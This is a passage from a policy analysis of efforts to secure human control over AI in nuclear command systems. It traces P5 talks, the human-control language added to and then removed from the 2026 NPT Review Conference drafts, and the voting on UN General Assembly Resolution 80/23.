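The P5 process would be the natural place to reconcile these wordings. It began with a conference in London in September 2009, and in its early years the five issued a joint statement after each conference. Those statements were often long and covered subjects from the verification of disarmament to a future ban on producing material for bombs. The recent entries on the process in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) are three brief national press releases and an extract from a British report.

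The chair rotates. The United States held it after the NPT conference of August 2022, Russia in 2023 and 2024, China by December 2024, and Britain from September 2025. The public record of their meetings is thin:

- In February 2023, officials met in Dubai to discuss reducing the risk of nuclear war. It was an expert-level meeting, meaning one below ministers, but the delegations included people from foreign ministries, defence ministries and armed forces, according to the Arms Control Association's *NPT Nuclear-Weapon States Meet in Dubai* (2023).
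- In February 2024 they met in Riyadh, and in July in Geneva. Russia announced both meetings without naming a subject for either.
- On 4 December 2024, less than three weeks after Lima, they met in Dubai again. They had "a candid discussion on nuclear doctrines", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China Chaired a P5 meeting on Nuclear Doctrines* (2024).
- Britain convened two meetings in its first months as chair, the later one in December 2025. It listed doctrines, perceptions of strategic risk and practical steps to reduce risk as the subjects.

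AI appears in none of these notices, and the talks have produced no joint statement on it. Officials may still have discussed it, since a day of talks on nuclear doctrine could easily touch on AI, but the public record contains no agendas or minutes to confirm it. People have long complained about this secrecy. In the European Leadership Network's *Overcoming disunity* (2020), Des Browne, who had proposed the London conference as British defence secretary, credited the five with becoming more open during Britain's previous turn as coordinator in 2019–20 but still saw room for improvement.

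The best public evidence on AI comes from Sahil Shah's April 2026 article on Britain in the European Leadership Network's *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference*. Shah wrote of "the absence of structured P5 engagement" on how AI is changing relations among nuclear-armed states. He wanted Britain to get technologists into the delegations and perhaps to set up a working group, which could develop minimum standards for human control. He also wrote that when the five discuss risk, they mostly go no further than naming its causes, on which they disagree, and that their exchanges on doctrine consist largely of formal presentations. So if AI did come up, it was probably in passing.

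### What the experts discussed

Experts from the five countries have talked about AI and nuclear command at length, but they could not commit their governments to anything.

Saltini's study came out of one such effort, which the US State Department funded. The European Leadership Network commissioned non-governmental experts to survey the Chinese, French, Russian and British literature, added its own research on the United States, and brought participants together for confidential discussions and two exercises. Saltini found agreement that a fully automated decision to use nuclear weapons would be unacceptable, but she could not tell how far the five meant the same thing by "humans in the loop". Chinese and Russian officials had said so little that she relied largely on scholars, military writers and indirect hints for those two countries. Her finding of agreement therefore partly reflects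 what experts there believed in 2023.

The Geneva Centre for Security Policy and the Strategic Foresight Group, an Indian think tank, also brought together non-governmental experts in a series of meetings. At an online session on 24 June 2024, participants noted that the P5 had not managed even a high-level declaration on human responsibility for nuclear decisions. According to the Centre's *P5 Experts Roundtable* (2024), they thought one "ought to be achievable" because the five had already made such statements individually or as the P3.

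That was too optimistic. China made its statement at Lima only five months later, and Russia's report came almost two years later. The participants may have been thinking of more general remarks about weapons, or of things officials had told them privately. Their argument is stronger now that the Chinese statement and the Russian report exist.

The same organisers held a roundtable in Geneva on 5 and 6 December 2024, just after the officials had met in Dubai. The summary, published in February 2025 as the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *High-level Roundtable on the Interface Between Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command*, contains more ambitious ideas. The experts wanted to keep neural networks, the technology behind today's language models, out of military systems altogether. They suggested joint guidelines against systems that might launch a pre-emptive strike based on a prediction,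 and a fast way to communicate if an AI system malfunctioned.

They also proposed, more modestly, that the five add AI terms to their glossary and hand the subject to a recently created experts' track attached to the official process. Both proposals imply that the official talks had not yet taken up AI in any organised way. The organisers call their summary their own best effort, not a consensus document, so none of these ideas counts as a government's position. However, in its *Roundtable on AI-NC3 Interface*, the Strategic Foresight Group mentions consultations with the disarmament ambassadors of all five countries, so officials did hear about the project.

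### Why the five have not said it together

The public record does not show whether any of the five governments has proposed a draft joint statement on AI to the others, or whether one of them blocked it. The experts' remark of June 2024 could mean either that somebody had tried and failed or that nobody saw any point in trying. Analysts and former officials can therefore only infer the reasons for the missing statement from how the five deal with each other on other issues.

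The war in Ukraine is the most obvious reason the five have no joint statement on human control. Their senior officials last met in December 2021, according to *The Potential of the P5 Process* (Countryman, 2025), and in January 2022 the five jointly affirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Britain was the first of the five to publish a human-control pledge, in June 2022, and by then the senior meetings had stopped. Shah adds that the Western members have since refused to treat Russia as a normal partner, and that Britain was reluctant to widen the agenda or send more senior officials. In a 2025 national report, the UK government accused Russia of "irresponsible nuclear rhetoric".

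The war explains much about the level and mood of the talks, but less about why the five have not issued a one-sentence joint statement. They kept meeting, and officials of any rank could have agreed to repeat jointly what their governments had already published.

Russia's attitude to the P5 is another obstacle. According to Strategic Simplicity, Moscow made clear in its 2026 report that it would not take on measures to reduce nuclear risk through the group while relations remain as they are. Since the P5 work by consensus, that alone could stop a joint statement if Russia regarded it as such a measure. China has been less rigid. Thomas Countryman, a former US official who wrote the article on the United States in the same European Leadership Network series as Shah's, complains that Beijing offers its participation in the P5 process as a substitute for direct talks with Washington. On AI,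 though, China made its promise at Lima to the United States alone.

The experts who met online in June 2024 gave other reasons for the five powers' caution: secrecy, competition, a belief that the technology was not ready, and even a denial that there were any risks. Secrecy and competition are good reasons not to tell a rival where one's command system uses AI, but weaker reasons to refuse a general statement, because agreeing to the Lima sentence reveals nothing about anyone's software. A government that thinks AI is too immature for nuclear decisions would give up especially little by making the promise.

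Countryman also blames the chairs and thinks that neither China nor Britain showed enough ambition, while Shah doubts that any chair can make up for a lack of political will. Shah is more persuasive, because four different governments have held the chair since 2022 with the same result. One of them was the United States, whose national security adviser publicly suggested in June 2023 that the P5 commit to human control.

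The remaining difficulty is the wording. Countryman took part in discussions on such texts in 2021, and by March 2026 he doubted that the five could even repeat their sentence about nuclear war, because each would probably insist on explanatory text that weakened it. A statement on AI would face the same problem. The P3 would presumably want the phrase "informing and executing", which China has avoided. China might want the statement to say that nuclear powers should not use AI-enabled systems to strike one another's strategic forces, a position that Saltini notes it has already taken. Russia would check the text for undefined terms.

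A joint statement as short as the Lima sentence would avoid most of these disputes. However, the P3 would be signing a statement that promises less than they already have, and they would have to decide whether Russian and Chinese signatures were worth that.

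## What happened when NPT members tried to write it down?

NPT review conferences seek consensus among the treaty's 191 members, nearly all of which have no nuclear weapons. For about two weeks in May 2026, the draft final document contained a sentence on human control. The conference president removed it the day before the conference ended, and the conference then failed over a different dispute.

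### The papers of 2022

France, Britain and the United States first brought the subject to an NPT conference in August 2022, in a joint working paper. Any member can submit a working paper, and the others do not have to approve or answer it. The three countries promised human control over the steps that inform and carry out "sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment", as the Arms Control Association quotes them.

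By using the word "sovereign", the three reserved the decision to use nuclear weapons for themselves, though they were willing to tell the other members something about how they would make it. That wording is awkward for a country that wants nobody to use these weapons at all, and similar wording in the 2023 US declaration on military AI had already met that objection.

The draft final document of 2022 dealt with technology more broadly than the human-control pledge. *The Nuclear Order and Emerging Technologies*, a report from King's College London, says the document called for steps to "better understand and minimize vulnerabilities" connected with new technologies and cyber capabilities. It also asked states to refrain from any actions with these technologies "that could increase nuclear risks". This would arguably cover unreliable warning software even if a president made the final decision.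 But the passage was so general that no government could have known what it had to stop doing, and the King's College report points out that the drafters did not explain how to carry out the steps. Russia then blocked the whole document because of its references to the Ukrainian nuclear power plant at Zaporizhzhia, which Russian forces had occupied.

Two groups of countries without nuclear weapons submitted papers on AI before the next attempt: the Stockholm Initiative in April 2025 and the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative in 2026.

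### Five drafts in sixteen days

The 2026 conference met in New York from late April under Do Hung Viet, Vietnam's ambassador to the UN. He circulated a first version of the final document, known as the zero draft, on 6 May, which left more than two weeks for negotiation, and four revisions followed.

The Arms Control Association and the UN have published parts of the paragraph on human control. The fullest version is in *NPT 2026 Draft Outcome Document* (2026), an anonymous comparison of the zero draft and the first revision, shared through the chatbot Claude with a notice that the content is unverified. Its wording matches the passages on human control and technology that the two organisations quote, although it numbers some other paragraphs differently. The document is unofficial but probably accurate on this point.

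| Draft | Date in May 2026 | On human control | On technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft | 6 | "effective maintenance of human control over nuclear weapons at all times" | Measures against the risks of "emerging technologies" |
| Revision 1 | 13 | "human control and involvement over decisions to employ nuclear weapons" | The same, with the words "in particular artificial intelligence" |
| Revision 2 | 16–17 | "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control" | Measures against the risks of AI |
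| Revision 3 | 21 | Nothing | "discussions on risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies" |
| Revision 4 | 22 | Nothing | Discussions on the same risks and benefits |

In the zero draft, Viet began the sentence on human control with the words "Pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons". This wording was easier for opponents of nuclear weapons to support, because it let them ask for human control without accepting that the weapons were there to stay. He also left out the word "sovereign". The rest of the paragraph asked for "transparent and evidence-based discussions" among all the treaty's members, and for work towards agreed measures against particular dangers, including interference with nuclear command and control and the "entanglement" of conventional and nuclear forces, which can make an attack on one look like an attack on the other. The P3 had offered no such discussions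 in 2022. Under the draft, the five would have had to discuss AI and nuclear weapons with the other members, not only among themselves.

The phrase "human control over nuclear weapons" is as loose as Britain's promise of June 2022. According to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026), many states supported the sentence, but several wanted it to require effective human control over decisions to use the weapons. Several also thought the draft did too little about AI in nuclear command systems.

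Viet accommodated both groups in the first revision. He named AI, following pressure from delegates described in the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*. If the anonymous comparison is right, he also narrowed the human-control sentence to "decisions to employ nuclear weapons". The phrase "human control and involvement" came from the P3, but he left out their words about "informing and executing", so his sentence was closer to the one from Lima.

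The same comparison contains a clause that may have mattered more than the definition of the decision. In it, the conference would have welcomed the "statements made to this effect" by the nuclear-weapon states. Adopting the document by consensus would have put all five, including Russia, on record as accepting that they had promised much the same thing. This would have been the nearest they had come to a joint statement, and they would have given up little, since the conference was only welcoming what they had already said.

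Viet's team wrote the second revision over the weekend of 16 and 17 May. *One Day To Go* (Elbahtimy, 2026), a commentary on the drafts, quotes the revision's call for the "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control" and mentions that the revision also included language on reducing the risks of AI. The text on human control was therefore still in the draft when the last week of the conference began, in wording at least as strong as before.

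On the Monday, Viet asked delegates to comment on the draft paragraph by paragraph. An automatic transcript of the afternoon session, the United Nations' *Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation* (2026), shows delegates arguing over whether to "welcome" or merely "note" efforts to improve the review process, and whether to write "peaceful" or "diplomatic" means. Late in the session, Viet reminded them they had reached paragraph 6 and had 85 to go. He had already told them he was looking for solutions and no longer for positions.

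Elbahtimy (2026) recalls in *The Clock Ticks Down* that by the end of the day it was obvious this method would not work. He remembers the delegates failing even to finish the preamble, but the transcript shows that they reached paragraphs 10 to 14, on nuclear inspections. They were still far from the section on disarmament, which contained the sentence on human control.

Viet published the third revision on Thursday 21 May. He had cut the operative paragraphs, which set out what members would do, from 93 to 45 and the preamble from 19 paragraphs to 7. He had also removed the sentence on human control and the reference to AI. Elbahtimy found that they had been replaced by a general phrase about discussing the risks and benefits of emerging technologies, in a list of topics for reducing nuclear risk. The nuclear powers could have discussed AI under that heading or chosen another topic. The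 revision also weakened the surrounding commitment, calling on the five to "explore voluntary measures" where the second revision had urged them to agree on measures necessary to prevent nuclear war.

The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), a press account of the last day, lists other passages that had been removed from the document by the fourth revision. They included calls for a promise not to use nuclear weapons first, a successor to the last US–Russian treaty limiting nuclear forces, and a halt to the production of material for bombs. Most of these would have required at least some of the five to change their policies. The sentence on human control was also removed, although the five had already promised, in some form, everything it called for.

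### Who supported the language and who opposed it

The most detailed account of the positions is *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026), a commentary for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, a group in Seoul that works to reduce nuclear risks. It describes support for human control as "unusually broad". The Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of some 120 mostly developing countries, was among the supporters, and Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland and South Korea also endorsed some version of the language. Cambodia stressed that the decision to use a nuclear weapon could not be delegated to an automated system.

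This mixed group included South Korea, which relies on American nuclear weapons for protection; Mexico, which campaigns against nuclear weapons altogether; and Switzerland, which led a coalition of middle-sized powers that wanted detailed measures to reduce nuclear risk. Either the earlier worry that such a sentence might legitimise nuclear use had faded, or it mattered less once the sentence began with the elimination of the weapons.

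Sethi and Samudra name only one opponent, Russia, which called the reference unnecessary. InDepthNews (2026) reports that Russia "alone" had opposed the language on AI in nuclear command in earlier drafts. The two accounts make it fairly likely that Russia objected. Whether it was alone is harder to establish, because civil society could not attend the smaller negotiating bodies, according to *NPT News in Review, Vol. 21, No. 3*, a bulletin from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. Another government could have opposed the text there, or in a private talk with Viet, without leaving a public record. Elbahtimy refers to more than one objector, writing that the deletion would ease objections from "states reluctant to commit to binding constraints on military AI", but he names none.

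Neither account explains what the Russians meant by "unnecessary". They may have thought that their own report to the conference, which promised "decisive human involvement and judgment", was enough, or that the subject did not belong in a document about the NPT. The undefined terms they had objected to in 2024 could also have been a reason, which would fit their objections to other parts of the draft. They complained that a "norm" against nuclear testing was too abstract. They wanted to delete a warning against undermining the authority of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, because there were no criteria for what undermined it. They also wanted to remove a paragraph on breaches of the treaty, partly because, they said, the draft already covered the point elsewhere.

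"Unnecessary" is by itself a weak objection to a sentence that Russia had more or less written. Russian diplomats could have made a better argument, which is that a government can interpret its own national statement as it likes and revise it in the next report. Once the whole conference adopts the same promise, every other member can quote it back and ask for an explanation. A state that distrusts many of those members, as Russia plainly did, might prefer to make the promise only in its national statements.

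Russia's objection does not fully explain the deletion either. Any member could have blocked the document, but Viet kept some language that nuclear powers disliked. The United States tried to remove language supporting the treaty that bans nuclear tests. The large majority in favour of that treaty resisted, and the language stayed, as Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* for the Arms Control Association's magazine. France declared that it could not accept any reference to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, a 2017 agreement that bans the weapons outright, but Viet kept a reference to it through the final draft.

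He could have treated the human-control sentence the same way and left Russia to decide whether to let the conference fail over it. Perhaps its supporters did not fight for it as hard as they fought for the test ban. Supporting a sentence in a first round of comments takes little effort, and these states had many other demands. Or perhaps Viet wanted to save his arguments with Moscow for more important subjects. In the last round he dropped two more paragraphs, on North Korea and on Zaporizhzhia, apparently because of Russian objections. Both explanations are guesses based on what stayed in the draft and what didn't.

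The P3 introduced the idea in 2022, but their role in 2026 is unclear. The published accounts do not list them among the states that pressed for it or among those that opposed it. Flatoff and Kimball write that the five nuclear powers, despite their quarrels, "worked together to methodically eliminate" specific commitments from the draft. They describe these as commitments to actions that would reduce the number and importance of nuclear weapons, which a commitment to human control would not do.

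Sethi and Samudra go further. They note that the nuclear-armed states had already faced a UN resolution on the subject the previous autumn, and they believe these states want to keep human responsibility for nuclear use open as "a bargaining chip for future negotiations". Their account of the conference does not support this. They report an objection by only one government, and all five had already made some version of the pledge in public, which left them little to bargain with. More likely, Russia did not want the sentence and the P3 did not care enough to insist on it.

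### Why the conference failed

Viet circulated the fourth revision on 22 May, the last day. He had bracketed paragraph 15 because members still disagreed about it. The paragraph included the words "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball anonymously that the American delegation insisted on keeping language that faulted Iran. Iran refused to accept it, and also objected that Viet had removed an earlier passage about attacks on its nuclear sites. The United States and Israel had bombed those sites in 2025 and 2026.

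After a day of consultations, Viet announced that there was no consensus. He never asked the members to adopt the document, so no state formally blocked it. He told reporters that the paragraph on Iran was "a very important reason" for the failure, but that more than one section had caused difficulties. European and Asian governments were unhappy about the missing paragraphs on Zaporizhzhia and North Korea, and many states without nuclear weapons thought the document required too little of the five. Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review, Vol. 21, No. 9* (2026) also describes the dispute over singling out Iran. InDepthNews quotes the group's complaint that the text seemed "written by the nuclear-armed States".

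It was the third review conference in a row to end without an agreed document. The last success was in 2010, and Elbahtimy (2026) remembers in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that the hall broke into applause.

AI had nothing to do with the collapse, as far as the public accounts show. Viet had already deleted the sentence on human control the day before the collapse. The American delegate said that his government had been ready to join a consensus on the fourth revision, and the Russian delegate regretted that Viet had not put that draft forward for adoption. If the United States and Iran had settled their dispute that afternoon, the members might well have adopted a final document that did not mention human control.

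The failure also lost members a way to question the nuclear powers about the pledge. In the third revision, Viet had proposed that future review conferences hold a session on each of the five nuclear powers, at which the other members could question it about its national report. The UN's disarmament office would collect the questions beforehand. Elbahtimy considered this the most concrete part of the draft and thought that the five had been reluctant to accept it. The American, French and Russian reports of 2026 all contain or recall a human-control pledge, so even without special text on AI, other governments could have used these sessions to ask what "informing and executing" covers, or how much judgment counts as "decisive".

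On the final day, the United States proposed adopting the paragraphs on the review process as a separate decision. Japan agreed, but Russia rejected the idea, and China's delegate argued that members could not pick one part out of a package. Viet concluded that there was no consensus on this either. The next review conference is due in 2031, with a first preparatory meeting in 2028.

### Beginning with inspections

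Some people would rather start with less controversial uses of AI. The King's College report looked for ways to bring new technology into the work of the NPT while avoiding "political pitfalls". One candidate is safeguards, the inspections and accounting by which the IAEA checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Software could help inspectors review camera footage or compare satellite images. According to the anonymous comparison, Viet's first two drafts noted that the IAEA's safeguards work had grown considerably while its funding was short.

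Such a project could also help with the problem of definitions. An inspector who gets an alert from a program, much like an officer who gets a missile warning, has to decide how far to trust it and what to check before acting. The inspector has far more time, and a mistake might lead to an unjustified inquiry but would not start a nuclear war. If members could agree on what a proper human check means in an inspection, they would have a worked example to discuss when they returned to nuclear command.

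Safeguards were among the most disputed subjects of the conference. On 18 May, Russia complained that the IAEA had been reforming its methods for 10 or 15 years without properly explaining the changes. It wanted the IAEA's member governments to approve any serious change, which would presumably include using AI to decide where to look. Iran wanted a new paragraph on keeping safeguards information confidential. Saudi Arabia, the Arab Group and Brazil asked Viet to delete a reference to assurance that a country has no *undeclared* nuclear material, while Japan and France defended it. Software that searches large amounts of data might help most with finding undeclared activity, so even a technical proposal would have become part of that dispute.

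One reported deletion is a small sign that members were wary of the subject. The zero draft contained a sentence on evaluating safeguards regularly, "including in light of technological developments", but according to the anonymous comparison, it was gone a week later.

Inspections may still be a good use of AI, and the IAEA does not need a final document from an NPT conference to try it. A more basic drawback of inspections as a first step towards the human-control pledge is that NPT safeguards apply mainly to countries that have given up nuclear weapons, while the pledge concerns the five nuclear-weapon states.

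## Why did most nuclear powers vote against a UN resolution demanding human control?

On 1 December 2025, almost five months before the NPT conference opened, the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 80/23 on human control over nuclear weapons. It passed with 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions, and the nuclear powers could not block the majority. Of the nine nuclear-armed states, six voted against (France, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States, Israel and North Korea) and three abstained (China, India and Pakistan). By then, five of the nine had said publicly that humans would control the decision to use their nuclear weapons.

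Mexico led the drafting. It began consultations in July 2025 and submitted the draft, L.56, on 16 October with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta, according to the catalogue entry for the United Nations' *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). Mexico's delegate assured the First Committee that the text would cost nothing and create no new process. Egypt voted in favour but regretted that Mexico had given up so much ambition in seeking agreement and that the nuclear-weapon states had rejected the text anyway, according to the machine-made transcript in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025).

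### What the Assembly asked for

The final text, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), has nine preambular paragraphs giving the background and reasons, and four operative paragraphs containing the requests.

In the preamble, the Assembly first reaffirms that only the total elimination of nuclear weapons can guarantee that nobody uses them. It recalls a passage on preventing nuclear war from its 1978 special session on disarmament. It then calls for urgent measures to reduce the risk in the meantime, and adds that these are no substitute for disarmament.

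In the next three paragraphs, the Assembly notes how widely armed forces are adopting AI and describes two concerns. The first is that AI-driven decision-making in nuclear command could weaken human control, distort what decision-makers see and leave them less time to act. The second is that AI systems can malfunction, be exploited by intruders and produce "hallucinations", which are false outputs that look plausible. The Assembly warns that either problem could lead to accidental, unintended or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

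The preamble then takes note of the Lima affirmation and urges "other similar explicit declarations". It explicitly connects the affirmation with military AI, which the two readouts had not done. It also quotes the P3's promise about "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions, but attributes it only to France and the United Kingdom, although the United States had made it with them in 2022. In the last paragraph of the preamble, the only one about benefits, the Assembly says that AI could help to verify disarmament and make it more transparent, and that AI applications related to nuclear weapons should help to reduce risk in support of disarmament.

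The operative paragraphs are short enough to take in order:

1. The Assembly "demands" that humans keep control and oversight of NC3 systems, including those that contain AI, until nuclear weapons are eliminated. This is a strong verb for a body that cannot compel any state to obey.
2. It urges nuclear-weapon states that have not yet done so to publish policies and doctrines that affirm this principle and put it into practice. The policies should also say that AI-enabled systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It asks these states to inform "relevant forums" about what they have done.
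3. It stresses the need for common understandings and confidence-building measures, which disarmament bodies and meetings of treaty members should develop within their existing mandates.
4. It puts the subject on the provisional agenda of its next session, in 2026.

The third paragraph referred to the NPT conference, the next large meeting of treaty members on nuclear weapons. Vietnam, whose ambassador would preside over the conference, voted for the draft.

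### What was new

| Subject | Existing pledges | Resolution 80/23 |
|---|---|---|
| What humans must control | The decision (Lima), or the decision and the critical actions before and after it (P3) | NC3 systems as a whole |
| AI starting a decision | Covered only by implication | AI-enabled systems must not do so autonomously |
| Publication | A sentence or two in a strategy, report or readout | Policies and doctrines that also put the principle into practice |
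| Reporting to others | Not mentioned | Voluntary information to relevant forums |
| Disarmament | Not mentioned in the Lima or P3 wording | Human control "pending the total elimination" of the weapons |

The most obvious difference is the resolution's wider scope. The P3 can exempt a step in the chain by declaring that it is not "critical", but the resolution's first operative paragraph allows no such exemption. It covers the satellites, the radio links and the software that schedules repairs.

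In another way, though, the demand is looser than the P3's own promise. "Control and oversight" of a system does not clearly require a person to take part in each thing the system does. The P3 wording rules out the earlier example, in which no officer checks how software classifies a missile warning. Under the resolution, a government might defend this arrangement on the grounds that a commander supervises the whole network and can switch the software off. The P3 could therefore have plausibly argued that they already met the central demand.

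The clause on initiating decisions is harder to interpret because the Assembly doesn't explain what counts as initiating one. The clause would cover a retaliation system that used AI to conclude, by itself, that it was time to launch. The Lima sentence doesn't rule out such a system if a human had switched it on beforehand. But the clause could also cover a warning program that automatically summons the president to a conference call.

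The requests for publication and reporting are milder than they look. States would inform others "voluntarily" and "without prejudice to national security", so each could withhold whatever it considered sensitive. The request is also addressed to "nuclear-weapon States", the NPT's term for the P5, so India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea could say that it did not apply to them. A P5 government could not easily publish one sentence and claim to have complied, though, because the Assembly wanted policies that put the principle into practice. Governments also have reasons to resist any disclosure about nuclear command.

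The disarmament language helped win votes from states without nuclear weapons. Zimbabwe's delegate said his country's vote was not a licence for any use or threat of use of nuclear weapons. Governments that intend to keep their weapons find the language less welcome, particularly the idea that AI in this field should serve disarmament.

### The count

The First Committee voted on 31 October 2025. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) gives the date as 6 November, but France was already explaining the P3's vote on 31 October. The United States, the United Kingdom, France and Russia had requested recorded votes on the draft or parts of it. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) lists these requests and the results.

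| Text | Committee: for, against, abstaining | Full Assembly: for, against, abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| Preambular paragraph on the technical faults of AI | 94, 8, 47 | 104, 7, 47 |
| Operative paragraph returning the subject to the agenda in 2026 | 101, 7, 43 | 104, 8, 44 |
| Resolution as a whole | 115, 8, 44 | 118, 9, 44 |

Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic were the only states without nuclear weapons to vote against the whole text in the Assembly, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Argentina and Burundi had also voted against it in committee, but the Central African Republic had not. None of the three is on Reaching Critical Will's list of states that explained their votes.

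Some supporters of the resolution also had concerns about the paragraph on technical faults. Switzerland abstained on it because it seemed to mix the weaknesses of all digital systems with those specific to AI. The Swiss also thought it might overstate the danger by suggesting that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident. Eight states in the full Assembly opposed even the paragraph on the agenda, which contains no claim about AI and no demand on anyone, so their objection went beyond the wording of the demands.

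### France, Britain and the United States

France, the United Kingdom and the United States gave one reason for opposing the resolution, in a single sentence of their *Explanation of vote* (2025). They said it "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. They then repeated their commitment to human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. So the Trump administration endorsed the wider American pledge in October 2025, seven months before its report to the NPT conference, in a statement explaining why it had opposed a resolution on the same subject.

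The complaint is accurate. The text covers only benefits related to disarmament and omits the better early warning and faster communications that the three governments hope to get from AI.

That complaint does not explain a vote against the resolution, because other states made much the same complaint and either abstained or voted in favour. Australia said the text would have benefited from more balance between risks and opportunities, but voted in favour (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting*, 2025). Switzerland also voted in favour, though it thought Mexico could have said more about how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. Japan, which relies on American nuclear protection, cited the need for balance and abstained. If the P3 had accepted the principle and only wanted a more balanced text, they could have done the same as any of these states.

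RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, argues that the nuclear powers also wanted to guard against the expectations that even a non-binding resolution can create about how states should behave. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, similarly attributes the opposition to a wish to avoid future commitments that could restrict strategy, though neither source cites an official who said so.

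The rest of the joint statement gives this reading some indirect support. In it, the three governments rejected any argument that the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons contributes to customary international law, the unwritten law that develops from what states do and accept as binding. They clearly pay attention to how texts they dislike might become binding. A recorded vote against the resolution makes it harder to claim later that they had accepted the Assembly's version of human control. But this is an inference, and they did not make this argument about L.56.

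In its *Explanation of vote* on other disarmament issues at the same session, the United States said it would reject all UN efforts "to assert control over AI". It was explaining its opposition to L.46, a separate draft on military AI in general. Klare considers the American vote on L.56 consistent with the same outlook, and he may be right about Washington's motives. But that outlook does not explain the French and British votes, since neither country opposed L.46 or abstained on it when it reached the full Assembly.

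### Russia

Russia gave fuller reasons the day before the vote. Its delegate said it was counterproductive to separate AI in nuclear command from the wider question of strategic stability, the overall balance that discourages nuclear powers from striking first. He said such sensitive matters belonged mainly to nuclear-armed states. He also called the draft premature because states had no shared understanding of AI or of human control, and said any commitment made without one would be speculative and open to many interpretations. He urged other delegations to vote against the draft.

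Russia had already made the point about definitions to the UN in December 2024, and ambiguities in the text partly justify it. But the Assembly asked for common understandings to be developed in its third operative paragraph. The real disagreement was about who should take part. Russia wanted the nuclear-armed states to settle the matter mostly among themselves, while Mexico and its supporters wanted everyone involved. Russia's preference would be more convincing if it were pressing for talks among the nuclear-armed states, but its 2026 NPT report ruled out new risk-reduction measures through the P5 for the time being.

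The same report contains an undefined Russian promise, so Russia's objection to undefined commitments seems to apply mainly to those written by other states.

### Israel and North Korea

Neither country appears in Reaching Critical Will's list of states that explained their votes on L.56. Both spoke about other nuclear drafts on 30 October, and Israel spoke again on 3 November, but neither mentioned L.56, so any account of their reasons is a guess.

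North Korea's reason is fairly easy to guess. Its delegate told the committee that no resolution should question or discuss his country's right to nuclear weapons. He was talking about other resolutions, but the same objection would apply to this one, which demands oversight of nuclear command and looks forward to the elimination of nuclear weapons.

Israel's vote is harder to explain. Voting in favour would not have meant admitting that it has nuclear weapons, since many states without them voted in favour too, and abstaining would have revealed even less. Israel also voted against L.46, as did North Korea, Russia and the United States, so it may object to UN texts on military AI in general, or it may have wanted to stay aligned with the United States.

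### China, India and Pakistan

India gave the clearest of the three explanations. Its delegate said that humans would make decisions to use nuclear weapons, more than three months before India's foreign secretary made the same promise in Geneva. He accepted that AI in NC3 raises questions, but said the subject was very complex and that states do not yet agree on what its concepts mean. He added that AI might improve NC3 and that nobody should stigmatise a whole technology. India shared parts of both the Russian and the Western objections, but abstained rather than voting against the resolution.

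ORF finds little sign that India will automate its nuclear command in the short to medium term, because its political leaders hold on to control so firmly. But it also argues that a rigid doctrine is too risky for a country with two nuclear-armed neighbours, and that India should upgrade its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). This would be a reason for India to promise human control of the decision itself but avoid a broad demand covering the entire system.

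China's and Pakistan's reasons are available only second-hand, from RSIS. It says Pakistan found the resolution too narrow, because AI also creates nuclear risks outside NC3, and thought it overlooked differences in how states manage these systems and disclose information about them. Pakistan had urged "all nuclear-weapon states" to endorse human control, so it apparently abstained because of the rest of the text.

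RSIS says only that China's reasoning resembled that of the other nuclear powers, which could mean Russia's argument or the P3's. China's comments on a different draft may be a better guide. There it objected to uniform standards of nuclear transparency and said each country should decide on such measures voluntarily, according to its own conditions. China could have objected to the request to publish doctrines for the same reason, even with the request's qualifiers. It had also kept to the short Lima wording rather than the P3's longer one, and the Assembly was now asking for control over the whole system. Abstaining let China avoid that demand without voting against a text that approvingly quoted its own promise.

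Four of the governments that did not support the resolution restated their pledges to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons while explaining their position. They would not agree to a version that other states had written and could ask them about every year. In *A New World Order Requires Bold Action*, an editorial for Reaching Critical Will, Bjertén and Varella (2025) take the votes of the nuclear-armed states and some of their allies as a signal of "grave danger". That goes too far if it means that these governments want to let AI launch nuclear weapons.

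### The next session

The subject is on the agenda of the Assembly's eighty-first session, which opened in September 2026. The First Committee debates for weeks before it votes, and in 2025 it reached the nuclear drafts only at the end of October.

Mexico has several suggestions from the previous year to draw on. Switzerland wanted more detail on what human control means specifically for nuclear weapons and on how the follow-up work should proceed. Japan offered to keep talking, and Australia encouraged Mexico to keep engaging the nuclear powers. The simplest change would be to add a paragraph recognising that AI might improve early warning and reduce false alarms. The sponsors would give up little by adding it, and the P3 would then have to support the text, abstain or give another reason for voting against it.

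## Would a human at the point of decision be enough?

The sponsors of the UN resolution were worried about more than machines launching missiles on their own. If software had distorted the warning of an attack, narrowed a president's options or left him less time to think, he could give every order himself and still have much less control over the outcome than the pledge suggests.

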